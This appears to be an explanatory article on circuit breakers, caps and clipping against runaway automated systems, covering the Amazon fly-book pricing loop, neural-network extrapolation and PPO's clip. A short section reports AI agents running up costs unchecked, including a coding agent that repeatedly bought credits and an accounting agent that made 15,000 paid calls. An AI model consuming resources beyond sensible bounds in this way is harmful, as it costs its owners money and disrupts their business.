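# Circuit breakers, hard limits and constraint layers against runaway automated systems

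## How automated loops run away, and what a bound does

Computer programs set prices, place trades, choose which posts people see and carry out long jobs with nobody watching. Many of them respond to the results of their own recent actions, directly or through other programs, and with the wrong settings an error grows on every pass. A bound is any engineered rule that keeps an automated system's outputs, actions or effects within a set range, whatever the system computes. Price caps, trading halts, spending limits and rules that send unusual cases to a person are all bounds. They exist to stop this growth of errors, which is easiest to see in a 2011 case that involved only two programs and two numbers.

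### The book about flies

Amazon lets outside retailers set prices with programs that factor in rivals' prices for the same title (The Register, *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*, 2011). *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes what two such programs did to the price of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print classic of developmental biology. A postdoc who wanted a copy for the lab found 15 used ones from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were both large and apparently legitimate.

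Over the following days a pattern emerged. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.2684$$

The more expensive copy was priced at $2,198,177.95 on the first day. Ten rounds of repricing multiply that by about 10.78, which gives a price within $50 of the $23,698,655.93 peak on 18 April.

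Then somebody noticed, and on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97. At one round a day, the old rules would take 51 rounds, about seven weeks, to bring the price back to its peak. After the first ten it would be roughly $1,455, which is high for a biology book but not so high that a shopper would be sure something had broken. By 23 April the price was climbing again and had reached $237.19, according to Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. The old multipliers would not produce that figure from $134.97, so somebody had probably changed a setting.

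The factor 1.2684 is the loop gain: the factor by which one round of a feedback loop multiplies a deviation. To see what the deviation is from, suppose each round turns a value x into a + gx. One value comes out of the round unchanged, x* = a/(1 − g), and the distance from it obeys

$$x_{n+1} - x^{*} = g\,(x_n - x^{*})$$

If g lies between −1 and 1, the distance shrinks and the loop settles. If g is above 1 or below −1, the distance grows each round, which is runaway amplification. When g is below −1, the value also overshoots to alternate sides of the resting point. The booksellers' rules had no constant term, so a was zero and the resting point was a price of zero. To bring the gain below 1, bordeebook would have had to cut its markup from 27% to less than 0.17%, and both prices would then have drifted down towards zero. No choice of the two multipliers leads to a sensible price, because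 neither program used any information about what the book was worth.

Each rule made some sense on its own. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else, while bordeebook had none, relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover the cost of buying the book elsewhere. The loop's gain depended on both rules, so neither seller could have worked it out from its own settings. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google on maintaining machine-learning software, calls this a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other through the world, even if their owners have no connection. One of its examples is a pair of stock-market models at different investment companies, where a bug in one changes what the other buys. The paper adds that loops of any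 kind are harder to detect when they work slowly.

### What a cap would have done

Eisen noted that the programs had no built-in "sanity check" on their prices. The simplest such check is a cap near the top of the plausible range, meaning the values a knowledgeable person would accept as possible. Two million dollars is clearly outside that range for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, even to someone who doesn't know exactly what the book is worth.

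Suppose bordeebook's program had a cap of $200 and the climb began at $134.97. In the next round, its price rises to $171.20. In the round after that, the program computes $217.16 but posts $200. The moment a bound activates is called a trip. From then on, profnath's program posts $199.66 each round, and bordeebook's computes $253.69 but posts $200. A cap in profnath's program alone would also have ended the growth, because each program bases its price on the other's.

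But the $200 contains no information about the book. If the seller had set the cap at $900, the two copies would have stayed at $900 and $898.47. The cap replaces an absurd price with the highest price somebody was willing to tolerate, and there is no reason to expect that price to be right.

The effect of a limit also depends on what the program does when it reaches it. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports a market experiment in which participants built pricing rules on a dashboard modelled on commercial tools. Simple if-then tools of this kind are still far more common in online retail than ones that learn. When a rule computed a price outside the permitted range, the dashboard could set the price to the maximum, set it to the minimum or keep the current price. In the fly-book loop, going to the maximum produces the $200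 plateau, while keeping the current price freezes bordeebook's copy at $171.20. Going to the minimum would make the price fall to the floor, climb until it exceeded the cap and fall again, for as long as the programs ran.

Amazon's own repricing tool now has bounds of this sort. Amazon's *Automate pricing* tells sellers to set a minimum price and, if they like, a maximum. Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* says that if a seller sets no maximum, the tool will keep offers from going significantly above recent prices. A limit based on recent prices suits both a $10 paperback and a $400 atlas, but how well it would contain a spiral depends on how far back "recent" reaches and whose prices count. For example, a ceiling of 1.5 times the previous day's price would never have stopped a loop that raised prices by 27% a day.

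### Running away without a loop

A model's output can also leave the plausible range in a single step, without any feedback, when the model extrapolates, which means predicting for inputs outside the region its training data covered. Many neural networks continue in something close to a straight line there. A model fitted to the prices of small flats will return a figure for an aircraft hangar, and that figure could be nonsense. Such an error may appear without the series of growing steps that gives somebody a chance to spot runaway feedback.

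Feedback and extrapolation can combine, because feedback carries a system outside the range its model learned from, and the model's behaviour there then sets the gain. In an invented example, a pricing model has learned from rival prices up to $150, and in that range it sets its price at 10 + 0.9x when a rival charges x. The rival matches each new price, so the gain is 0.9 and the price settles at $100. Suppose that above $150, where the model has no data, its curve continues with a slope of 1.2. This creates a second equilibrium at $175, which is unstable. If a shock pushes the price to $170, it returns to $100, slowly at first. If the shock pushes it to $180, the next rounds give $181, $182.20 and $183.64, and the price keeps rising. Tests at prices up to $150 would all have shown a stable loop.

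A cap helps much more here than it did for the booksellers, provided it is low enough. A cap of $160 keeps the price below the unstable point of $175, so the loop brings it back to $100. If the cap is $200, a price that passes $175 climbs to $200 and stays there. How useful a bound is therefore depends heavily on whether the system corrects itself within it, and someone choosing between $160 and $200 would have no obvious way of knowing where the unstable point was. A shock to $180 is a novel situation, meaning one that the training data didn't cover or that the designer who set the bound didn't consider.

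### Where a bound can act, and what it counts

Engineers place bounds at different points in a system. The table sorts them by what they act on and gives a version of each that the booksellers might have used.

| What the bound acts on | Usual form | A bookseller's version |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | Clipping: replace any value beyond a limit by the limit itself | Post $200 whenever the program computes more |
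| The set of permitted outputs | Constraint layer: a final computation that moves the output to the nearest point of a permitted set | Adjust a whole catalogue so that no used copy costs more than a new one |
| The training objective | Constrained reinforcement learning: train an agent to maximise reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit | Train the program to earn all it can while complaints stay under a set rate |
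| The running process | Trading halt, or a shield that blocks or replaces an action when a model of the environment says it is too risky | Suspend repricing of a title that has risen 50% in a week |
| Who decides | Review trigger: send a case to a person when a score or output crosses a threshold | Ask the owner before posting any price above $500 |

Clipping is so common because it requires no knowledge of how the program reached its figure, but it acts only after the figure has gone wrong. A limit in the training objective acts much earlier, but it holds only on average, over situations like those in training, so it offers the least assurance in a new one. A halt breaks the loop itself and also stops the ordinary business that ran through it.

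A limit can also fail because it counts the wrong thing. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an old project and then travelling for two weeks. The agent got into a loop, reviewing the same data repeatedly, and the account bought another $5 of credit each time it ran out, on some days more than 20 times. The bill came to just under $500. Each purchase was reasonably limited to $5, but nothing limited the number of purchases.

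Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports the other case, which comes from the security firm Mandiant. A company's accounting agent made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions. That is a little over $3 a call and at least four calls a second. Neither account describes amplification. The loop seems to have repeated at a gain of about 1, and the total rose linearly.

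The accounting agent would never have tripped a limit per step, such as $10 a call. A limit per unit of time, such as one call a second, would have slowed it, but it could still have spent about $12,000 in an hour. A limit of $1,000 on the running total would have stopped it after some 300 calls, in little more than a minute. A price is the running total of all its changes, which is why a cap ended the booksellers' growth. Under a rule against raising a price by more than 10% a day, the climb from $134.97 to the peak would have taken 127 days instead of 51, which is useful only if somebody looks at the listing in those extra weeks. A system in continuous use will eventually reach any fixed total, so in practice the owner resets the count every month or so, which turns the limit into one per unit of time, with a long unit.

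### Misses and false trips

A false trip occurs when a bound triggers in a situation that needed no intervention, and a miss occurs when it fails to trigger in one that did. Loosening the threshold produces more misses and tightening it produces more false trips, because harmless and harmful cases can have the same value on whatever the threshold measures. For example, some out-of-print books sell for $1,000, but a pricing loop may also reach that price in its ninth round.

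Loosening the limit on a loop that amplifies delays the stop only a little. At the booksellers' gain, a cap ten times higher allows fewer than ten extra rounds. This supports the advice of Sculley and colleagues, who recommend limiting the actions of any live system as a sanity check. They say the limits should be broad enough not to trip spuriously, and that a tripped limit should lead to an alert and a manual investigation. Following this advice is more expensive for a loop like the accounting agent's, where a budget ten times larger means a loss ten times larger.

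If the costs are known, the best threshold follows from them. Let p be the probability that a case is a real runaway, c_M the cost of missing it and c_F the cost of a false trip. Tripping costs (1 − p)c_F on average and not tripping costs p·c_M, so the bound should trip when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false trip, the bound should trip whenever the probability of a runaway is above about 1%, and nearly all the trips close to that threshold will be false. The share of false trips rises when runaways are rare. If 100 of a million listings are runaways, a test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 99 correct trips and about 10,000 false ones.

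Sellers' complaints about Amazon suggest how false trips affect the people whose listings are stopped. Amazon warns sellers that it checks for potential pricing errors and may deactivate a listing in serious cases. One seller replied that the check had flagged a Pokémon card as too expensive at $1 with free shipping, and that support staff advised lowering the price. Seller_GK5kQEXpZI6fr, in *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error*, reported losing a listing for a product that other shops sold at around £149, because Amazon's reference price was £50. Another seller answered that Amazon itself had last charged £50, in April. Seller_kCQyfTeKnf6eX, in *Potential High Pricing Error*, asked why Amazon had deactivated a book at $10.95. A bookseller on the same forum wrote that the check had disabled thousands of listings, far too many to fix by hand, and that the bookseller's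 firm now just left them. These posts come from aggrieved sellers and don't show how often the check trips falsely. The bookseller's remark is still the most worrying, because an alert that people have stopped reading will not help when the price really is wrong.

The £50 reference also shows how a threshold goes out of date. Sculley and colleagues describe the same problem in machine-learning systems, where engineers choose a cut-off by hand and it may no longer be valid after the model retrains on new data. They suggest relearning the threshold from held-out data, which are examples kept back from training, so that it changes with the model. This helps less in a novel situation, because the held-out examples come from the same past as the training data, and the p in the formula is then close to a guess.

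## How neural networks behave outside their training range

Whether a bound trips in a new situation depends on what the model computes there. A neural network's output in such a situation often depends more on the network's design than on its training data, because the data contain no examples of that situation to correct the output.

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of known examples. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function called the activation. The results become the inputs to the next layer. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

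With a single input x, a ReLU unit computes max(0, wx + b), whose graph is flat on one side of x = −b/w and slopes on the other. A layer of these units adds up to a line made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per unit. Training can make this line look like a smooth curve by putting the bends where the curve turns. In *Exactness at Inference*, a paper on when models generalise beyond their data, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of twelve units. Raising the number of examples from 5 to 150 cut the error by a factor of about eight. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly moved the bends to better places.

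Beyond the last bend, no unit is left to change the slope, so the final piece continues as a straight line for ever.

### A curve with a ceiling

Suppose that spending x thousand dollars a week on advertising brings a shop 100x/(x + 10) orders. Each additional thousand dollars brings fewer orders than the last, and no budget brings more than 100. The shop has never spent more than $10,000 in a week, so a network trained on its records has examples only for x between 0 and 10.

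At x = 10 the curve has reached 50 orders and is rising by 2.5 orders per extra thousand dollars. If the network matches the curve's height and slope there, it continues along the line 50 + 2.5(x − 10). At x = 20 this line gives 75 orders, tolerably close to the true value of 66.7, but at x = 100 it gives 275 when the true value is 90.9. A real network may well do worse, because its last piece is a chord across a flattening curve, and such a chord is steeper than the curve at its far end. A chord from x = 8 to x = 10 has a slope of 2.78, which gives a prediction of 300 at x = 100.

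The error does the most harm when a program acts on it. Suppose each order earns $500 before advertising costs. The straight line predicts that every extra $1,000 of advertising brings in $1,250, so a program that maximises predicted profit will raise the budget without limit. On the true curve, extra advertising stops paying for itself at about $12,400 a week. Clipping the predictions at 100 orders would stop the program only at $30,000 a week, even though 100 is the true ceiling. By then the prediction is a third too high, and the shop makes about half the profit it could.

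### How soon the line becomes straight

The algebra of ReLU units shows only that the line becomes straight eventually, and the last bend could lie far outside the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how quickly it happens. Start at the origin, go a distance t in some direction v, and then go a further h. Their first theorem is that the network's output f satisfies

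$$f\big((t+h)\,v\big) - f(t\,v) \;\to\; \beta_v\,h \qquad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where β_v is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε. This is what a rate of O(1/t) means: at ten times the distance, the guaranteed gap between the slope and its final value is ten times smaller.

The proof covers two-layer networks trained with a squared-error loss, and it assumes that they are infinitely wide, start from random weights of a certain scale and learn in infinitely small steps. Under those conditions, training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and is much easier to analyse. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) extended the linear result to fully connected networks with any number of layers in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural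 Nets with Hadamard Product*. But every real network has finite width, and Guo, He and Morel (2026) point out in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the equivalence fails for such networks.

The evidence that real networks' predictions become linear outside the training data comes from experiments. Xu and colleagues trained networks of two and four layers on squares, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each trained network they picked 5,000 random directions, took 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the data outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. R-squared, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. A true quadratic over the same range would score roughly 0.95, so these scores indicate that the predictions nearly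 always became close to linear right from the edge of the data.

A straight continuation is correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, with enough examples, the same kind of very wide two-layer network recovers a linear target everywhere, provided the training data cover every direction from the origin. For d inputs, as few as 2d examples are enough if there is one in each direction along d perpendicular axes. In the experiments, errors outside the training range were much larger when the researchers held one input constant or kept some inputs positive, even though the target was still linear.

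Raw business data such as prices, budgets and headcounts don't meet this condition, because they are never negative and so leave most directions from the origin empty. Subtracting the average from each input, which is routine, puts the origin among the data, but it doesn't help with inputs that always move together. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. The data have no examples in the direction of a camel outside a desert, so the network's behaviour there is unpredictable.

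### Smooth and saturating activations

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Rocha and colleagues trained three networks of 64 units on x² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted it almost exactly in that range. Outside it, the ReLU network followed a line of slope about 6. The sigmoid network levelled off, because its units do so in both directions, but it did so near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest value in the training data was 9. Levelling off therefore keeps the output finite, but the output can still be far from any value in the training data.

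The third activation was GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A single GELU unit flattens out on only one side, but the network's output kept growing in both directions because fitting x² takes some units that flatten on the left and some that flatten on the right. At x = 200, its output was about 1,100, while the true value was 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 diverged on both sides. A straight-line continuation can therefore be far too low, and an upper limit will not catch that error.

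Wu and colleagues proved that, in the same very wide limit, networks that multiply their layers together extrapolate as polynomials. With suitable data, a network of degree two recovers a quadratic target exactly. For other targets, a polynomial's error can grow faster than a line's. For example, a quadratic that matches the shop's curve in height, slope and curvature at x = 10 peaks at 62.5 orders, then falls to about −738 at x = 100.

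Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. Networks using tanh, an S-shaped function, extrapolated well on a tanh target if the training range was wide enough, but badly on other functions. Two-layer networks with quadratic units could extrapolate a quadratic, but four-layer ones produced higher powers and failed. Matching the activation to the target is useful only to someone who already knows the target's shape.

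### Falling back to a constant

Experiments on image and text models have found something quite different. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs with added noise or sketches in place of photographs. As the inputs grew stranger, the predictions drifted towards a constant, and it was usually close to the best guess possible without looking at the input:

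$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i)$$

Here the y_i are the N correct answers in the training data and L is the loss. With squared error, c* is the average of these answers. For an ordinary classifier, c* is the share of each class in the training data.

They propose that the weights respond strongly to a fairly narrow set of patterns shared by the training inputs. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then comes mainly from the biases, which are the same for every input, and in the networks they examined the biases added up to something close to c*. They measured each of these steps in small networks trained on handwritten digits and photographs. They also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors, and they can't fully explain when the reversion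 happens.

If the shop's past budgets were spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, c* would be 30.7 orders. At x = 100 that is a third of the true figure, but it is still an ordinary number of orders. Rocha and colleagues consider reversion the more dangerous failure in some respects, because a plausible figure raises less suspicion than a steep ramp.

| Continuation of the shop's curve | Where it is typical | Value at x = 100 (truth 90.9) | Would limits of 0 and 100 trip? |
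|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | ReLU or GELU networks with few inputs and an unrestricted output | 275 | Yes, from x = 30 |
| Quadratic | Networks that multiply layers together | −738 | Yes, from about x = 42 |
| Plateau | Sigmoid or tanh networks | Depends on the weights | Only if the plateau is outside the limits |
| Average of the training data | Image and text models on unfamiliar inputs | 30.7 | No |

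According to Rocha and colleagues, whether a network's output follows a straight line or approaches a constant outside its training range depends on the setting. Classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and many large networks contain normalisation layers that rescale their internal signals. A network that predicts an unrestricted number from a few inputs has neither feature, and its output diverges.

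The two sets of experiments also changed their inputs differently. Xu and colleagues made inputs steadily larger by following rays outwards. A noisy photograph is no larger than a clear one, because pixel values have a fixed range, and the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues likewise limits inputs to a length of 1. It therefore seems better to expect a straight line by default for prices, budgets and other quantities that can grow tenfold, unless something in the network rescales them.

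A network's tendency to revert to a constant output on unfamiliar inputs can be useful, because the designer's choice of loss determines that constant. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each possible response to a photograph: +1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a model that reverts to predicting average rewards declines. As they added noise to the photographs, the model declined more often, while a standard classifier, which was not trained with the option to decline, never did. A rise in declined answers could therefore trigger a review.

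### Why the data leave the continuation open

More careful training within the same range can't be relied on to fix any of this. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate the reason with the sine function and a polynomial that imitates it, the Taylor polynomial of degree nine:

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}$$

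Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial differ by at most about 0.007. At 2π the sine is back at 0 but the polynomial is about 12, and at 3π the polynomial is nearly 800. Measurements taken between −π and π with even a little noise would fit both curves and infinitely many others.

They make this precise with a limit on any method of choosing between two candidate curves. Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the curves over the training range, n the number of measurements and σ the standard deviation of the noise. For at least one of the two curves, the chance of choosing correctly is no more than

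$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.01 and σ is 0.5, a hundred measurements give at most a 54% chance, hardly better than tossing a coin. Ten thousand raise the limit to 84%.

The limit applies only when noise hides the difference between the sine and its imitation. Without noise, a good enough method could tell them apart. The researchers' main sine test had no noise, yet their network, trained on plain x, had an average error of 156% between π and 3π, compared with 0.3% inside the training range. So the data may not determine how the function continues, and even when they do, ordinary training may not find the continuation.

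Pretraining on other data can also affect how a model extrapolates, sometimes helpfully and sometimes not. Aguilar and colleagues also tested two pretrained models without adjusting their weights. TimesFM, a time-series forecaster, continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%. But when they supplied values from the polynomial, its forecast was again close to a sine, and its error against the polynomial was 99.8%. Pretraining had apparently biased it towards cycles. TabPFN, a model for tables of data, had an error of 226% on the sine. When it was given examples of x² for x between 1 and 2, its predictions for x up to 10 never went much above 4, the largest training output, while the true value rose to 100. These tests used only a few artificial curves, so they don't establish how often either behaviour occurs on real data. They do show that the type of model is a poor guide to how it will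 extrapolate once pretraining is involved, so a designer would have to test each model separately.

### Confidence far from the data

One safeguard is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is and block those that are too uncertain. A common method is to train several networks separately on the same data, known as an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions disagree. Another is to measure the distance from the input to the nearest training example.

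Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble doesn't indicate how wrong they are when they all extrapolate in the same way. Suppose several networks model the shop's orders, with their last bends at various points between x = 8 and x = 10. Their predictions for x = 100 will lie between 275 and 300, a spread of only 25 orders, although all of them are wrong by around 200. Rocha and colleagues measured this effect on a function that falls with the square of the distance from the origin. Beyond the training distances, the ensemble's disagreement was only 9% of its error, because every ReLU network continued in a straight line in the same direction.

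Disagreement between networks does sometimes work as a warning. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 networks, identical except for their random seeds, on two examples, that 0 gives 0 and 1 gives 1. Between 0 and 1 the networks disagreed widely, so an ensemble would have given a warning there. When the researchers added a little noise to the training inputs, the networks agreed much more closely, even though the noise contained no information about the true values in the gap. The added agreement came from the assumption that nearby inputs have similar outputs, and in an ensemble it would have looked like confidence.

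Rocha and colleagues ran their main test of uncertainty on sin(x² + y²), which forms rings around the origin. The training examples lay at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and the test queries at 2.2 to 4. Since the function repeats whenever x² + y² grows by 2π, someone who knows the formula can match 56.3% of the test queries to values inside the training range, while the other 43.7% have no match there. An ensemble of six networks did about equally badly on both groups, and the disagreement among the networks was less than a quarter of the ensemble's error.

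Both uncertainty measures also ranked the queries backwards. In a random pair of one matched and one new query, the matched query had the higher uncertainty 69% of the time by distance and 67% of the time by disagreement. This is due to the rings, as the matched queries happened to lie farther out.

The backwards ranking is weaker evidence against distance alarms than it seems. It counts a query as answerable if someone with the formula could answer it, but the networks didn't have the formula and got those queries wrong too, so an alarm that blocks their output there is working as intended. The result also comes from only one artificial function, chosen because it repeats. The ensemble's false confidence is the more serious problem, since a threshold on disagreement would let through errors several times larger than the disagreement suggests. A distance alarm tends to stop the system unnecessarily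 rather than let errors through, and it will cause many false trips wherever the model extrapolates well.

### What helps

Rocha and colleagues conclude from these failures that a model is right outside its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. A ReLU network has the right structure for |x|, which consists of two straight lines, and continues it with almost no error. As a practical rule, this seems too strict, because rough accuracy over a short distance is often enough. The shop's straight line, for example, was only 12.5% too high at twice the largest budget in its records. But the rule does explain why the most effective remedies build the right structure into the model by hand.

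For the shop, it is enough to take reciprocals. If y = 100x/(x + 10), then

$$\frac{1}{y} = 0.01 + 0.1\cdot\frac{1}{x}$$

A straight line fitted to 1/y against 1/x therefore gives the correct 90.9 orders at x = 100. The method requires knowing that the curve belongs to this family, but not knowing the numbers 100 and 10 beforehand. It is also sensitive to noise. If the fitted constant is 0.008 instead of 0.01, the predicted ceiling rises from 100 orders to 125.

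Real data show the same pattern. Aguilar and colleagues predicted the orbital periods of planets from their distance to their star and the star's mass. They trained their models on 1,881 planets orbiting their star at less than half the Earth-Sun distance, and tested them on 481 planets farther out. A neural network had an error of 79%. Kepler's third law is linear in the logarithms of these quantities, and an ordinary linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A neural network on the same logarithms still had an error of 61%, so accurate extrapolation required a suitable model as well as suitable inputs.

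Other transformations bring new inputs back into the old range. When Aguilar and colleagues replaced x with the pair (sin x, cos x), every input beyond π fell among values already covered by the training examples. The neural network's error on the sine dropped from 156% to 0.3%, and TabPFN's from 226% to 0.1%. In images of lymph nodes, stain colours differ between hospitals, and a tumour detector trained at three hospitals did much worse at another. Converting all the images to a common stain raised the detector's chance of ranking a random tumour image above a random normal one from 75% to 98%.

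A partly correct transformation can be worse than none. In a test with four interacting periodic inputs, transforming some of them correctly and leaving the others raw gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for no transformation. Accuracy inside the training range did not reveal this kind of problem. In a related test, a transformation with a 10% error in its frequency fitted the training range slightly better than the exact one, but its error outside that range was about 30 times higher.

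Engineers can also build the structure into the network. A classic algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points repeatedly adds the length of each road to the best distance found so far and keeps the minimum. Xu and colleagues compared two graph neural networks, which compute on points and the links between them. One added up the information from neighbouring points, as is usual, and the other took the minimum. Taking the minimum is the algorithm's only nonlinear step, so the second network only had to learn addition, which ReLU units extrapolate correctly. They trained it on maps of 20 to 40 points, and it extrapolated well to maps of 50 to 70 points with longer roads, while the summing network did not.

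Collecting data over a wider range requires no such insight. If the shop had tried budgets of up to $30,000, the straight continuation would start from 75 orders with a slope of 0.625 and give about 119 at x = 100. That is still above the ceiling, but the error is 28 orders instead of 184. The error falls this much because the curve has flattened by $30,000. For a curve that keeps bending, such as x², a wider range only makes the large errors begin further out.

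Even a little data from beyond the usual range can help in choosing between models. Cross-validation, the standard method, holds back random parts of the training data and tests each candidate on them. Aguilar and colleagues used it to choose the inputs for a model that had to continue a sine wave. The candidates were sine and cosine, two sets of polynomials, and plain x. Cross-validation picked sine and cosine in 81% of 300 trials and a polynomial set in the rest. When they instead tested the candidates on a strip just outside the rest of the data, sine and cosine did best every time, because the polynomials had already begun to diverge there. The shop could do something similar by training on budgets of up to $8,000 and testing on those between $8,000 and $10,000.

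*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes another approach, called transductive, in which the model predicts the value at a new point from a known training point and the difference between the two. Even if the new point is unlike the training data, the model only has to combine the training point and the difference in a new way, provided both are similar to those seen in training. It turns each into a list of numbers, multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products.

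The method did well on repeating functions, including one that grew as it repeated, and poorly on polynomials. When a simulated robot arm had to push an object to places on the side of the table where it had never practised, the average miss was 0.02, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary network and 0.012 for the expert demonstrations. On the easier task of reaching for a point, a plain linear model did just as well. The method can extrapolate only a limited distance, because no difference between two training points can exceed the width of the training range. Netanyahu and colleagues found that predictions stayed accurate for about one such width beyond the data, which for the shop means a budget of $20,000 at most.

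## Clipping outputs, rewards and estimates

Clipping, the simplest bound on a model's output, is a single formula:

$$\operatorname{clip}(x, \text{low}, \text{high}) = \min(\max(x, \text{low}), \text{high})$$

Clipping removes impossible values but leaves plausible errors alone. With limits of 0 and 100, the shop's straight-line prediction of 275 orders for a budget of $100,000 becomes 100, which is still about 9 too high. The prediction of 75 orders for $20,000 is about 8 too high, but it doesn't change because it is within the limits.

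Clipping also discards information. Budgets of $30,000 and $300,000 both give 100 orders, so anyone who sees only the clipped figure can't tell a prediction at the limit from one far beyond it. Storing the raw value as well takes almost no extra space. Losing this information matters more inside a learning algorithm, because training follows slopes, and the graph of a clipped value is flat outside the limits.

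### Clipping inside learning

Each training step uses the gradient to move a network's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a set limit. With a limit of 5, the gradient (30, 40), whose length is 50, becomes (3, 4). This keeps the direction, but the size of the step no longer reflects how steep the error was. Clipping each entry separately at 5 gives (5, 5), which also changes the direction. Both methods limit only a single step, so a thousand steps in the same direction can still move the weights far.

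In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers often clip these actions, replacing any value outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. If a motor accepts commands between −1 and 1 and the agent requests 3, the motor receives 1. This reliably limits what the motor does. But requests of 1.2, 3 and 50 all have the same result and earn the same reward, so the rewards don't teach the agent to bring its requests back into range.

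Clipping rewards can change what an agent learns to do. The deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned to play many Atari games, trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), this stabilises training but significantly changes which policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal. In a bowling game with a single throw, for example, knocking down one pin and knocking down all ten both earn 1. The paper instead uses an invertible function that compresses large values, so a strike still counts for more than a single pin. Designers also bound the scores that learned reward models give a language model's answers during training.

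### How far PPO's clip limits the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has a clip at its centre, and *BandPO* (2026) describes clipping as the dominant approach in reinforcement learning for language models. PPO collects a batch of actions from the current policy and then updates the policy several times on that batch. The further the policy moves, the less the batch reveals about it, so PPO tries to keep the new policy close to the old one. For each sampled action a in situation s, it computes the ratio of the new probability to the old and maximises the average of a clipped expression:

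$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}, \qquad \min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action was than average, and ε is often 0.2. With that value, once a good action's probability has risen by more than 20%, the expression is flat and the action no longer affects the update. The minimum keeps the unclipped term when the ratio has moved the wrong way. If a good action's ratio has fallen to 0.7, the clipped term alone would also be flat, and the action would do nothing to raise its probability again.

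A flat objective doesn't keep the ratio within its limits. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all its test tasks, where the upper limit was 1.2. All actions share the same weights, so an update made for one action can push another action's ratio further out of range. The condition for this held in 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task.

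The ratio can stay within its limits while the probabilities of actions PPO did not sample change greatly. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and PPO samples the first. A change to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leaves the ratio at 1, even though the policy can no longer choose the third action. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is infinite for this change, and Wang and colleagues prove that the clip can't bound it in general. Their version of PPO triggers on the KL divergence and reverses the objective's slope beyond the limit, which pushes the policy back.

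The ratio is an even worse measure for language models, because they choose each token (a word or part of one) from a huge vocabulary of mostly improbable options. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the limits, though the probability rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 lowers it by 19 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.808, which is within the limits.

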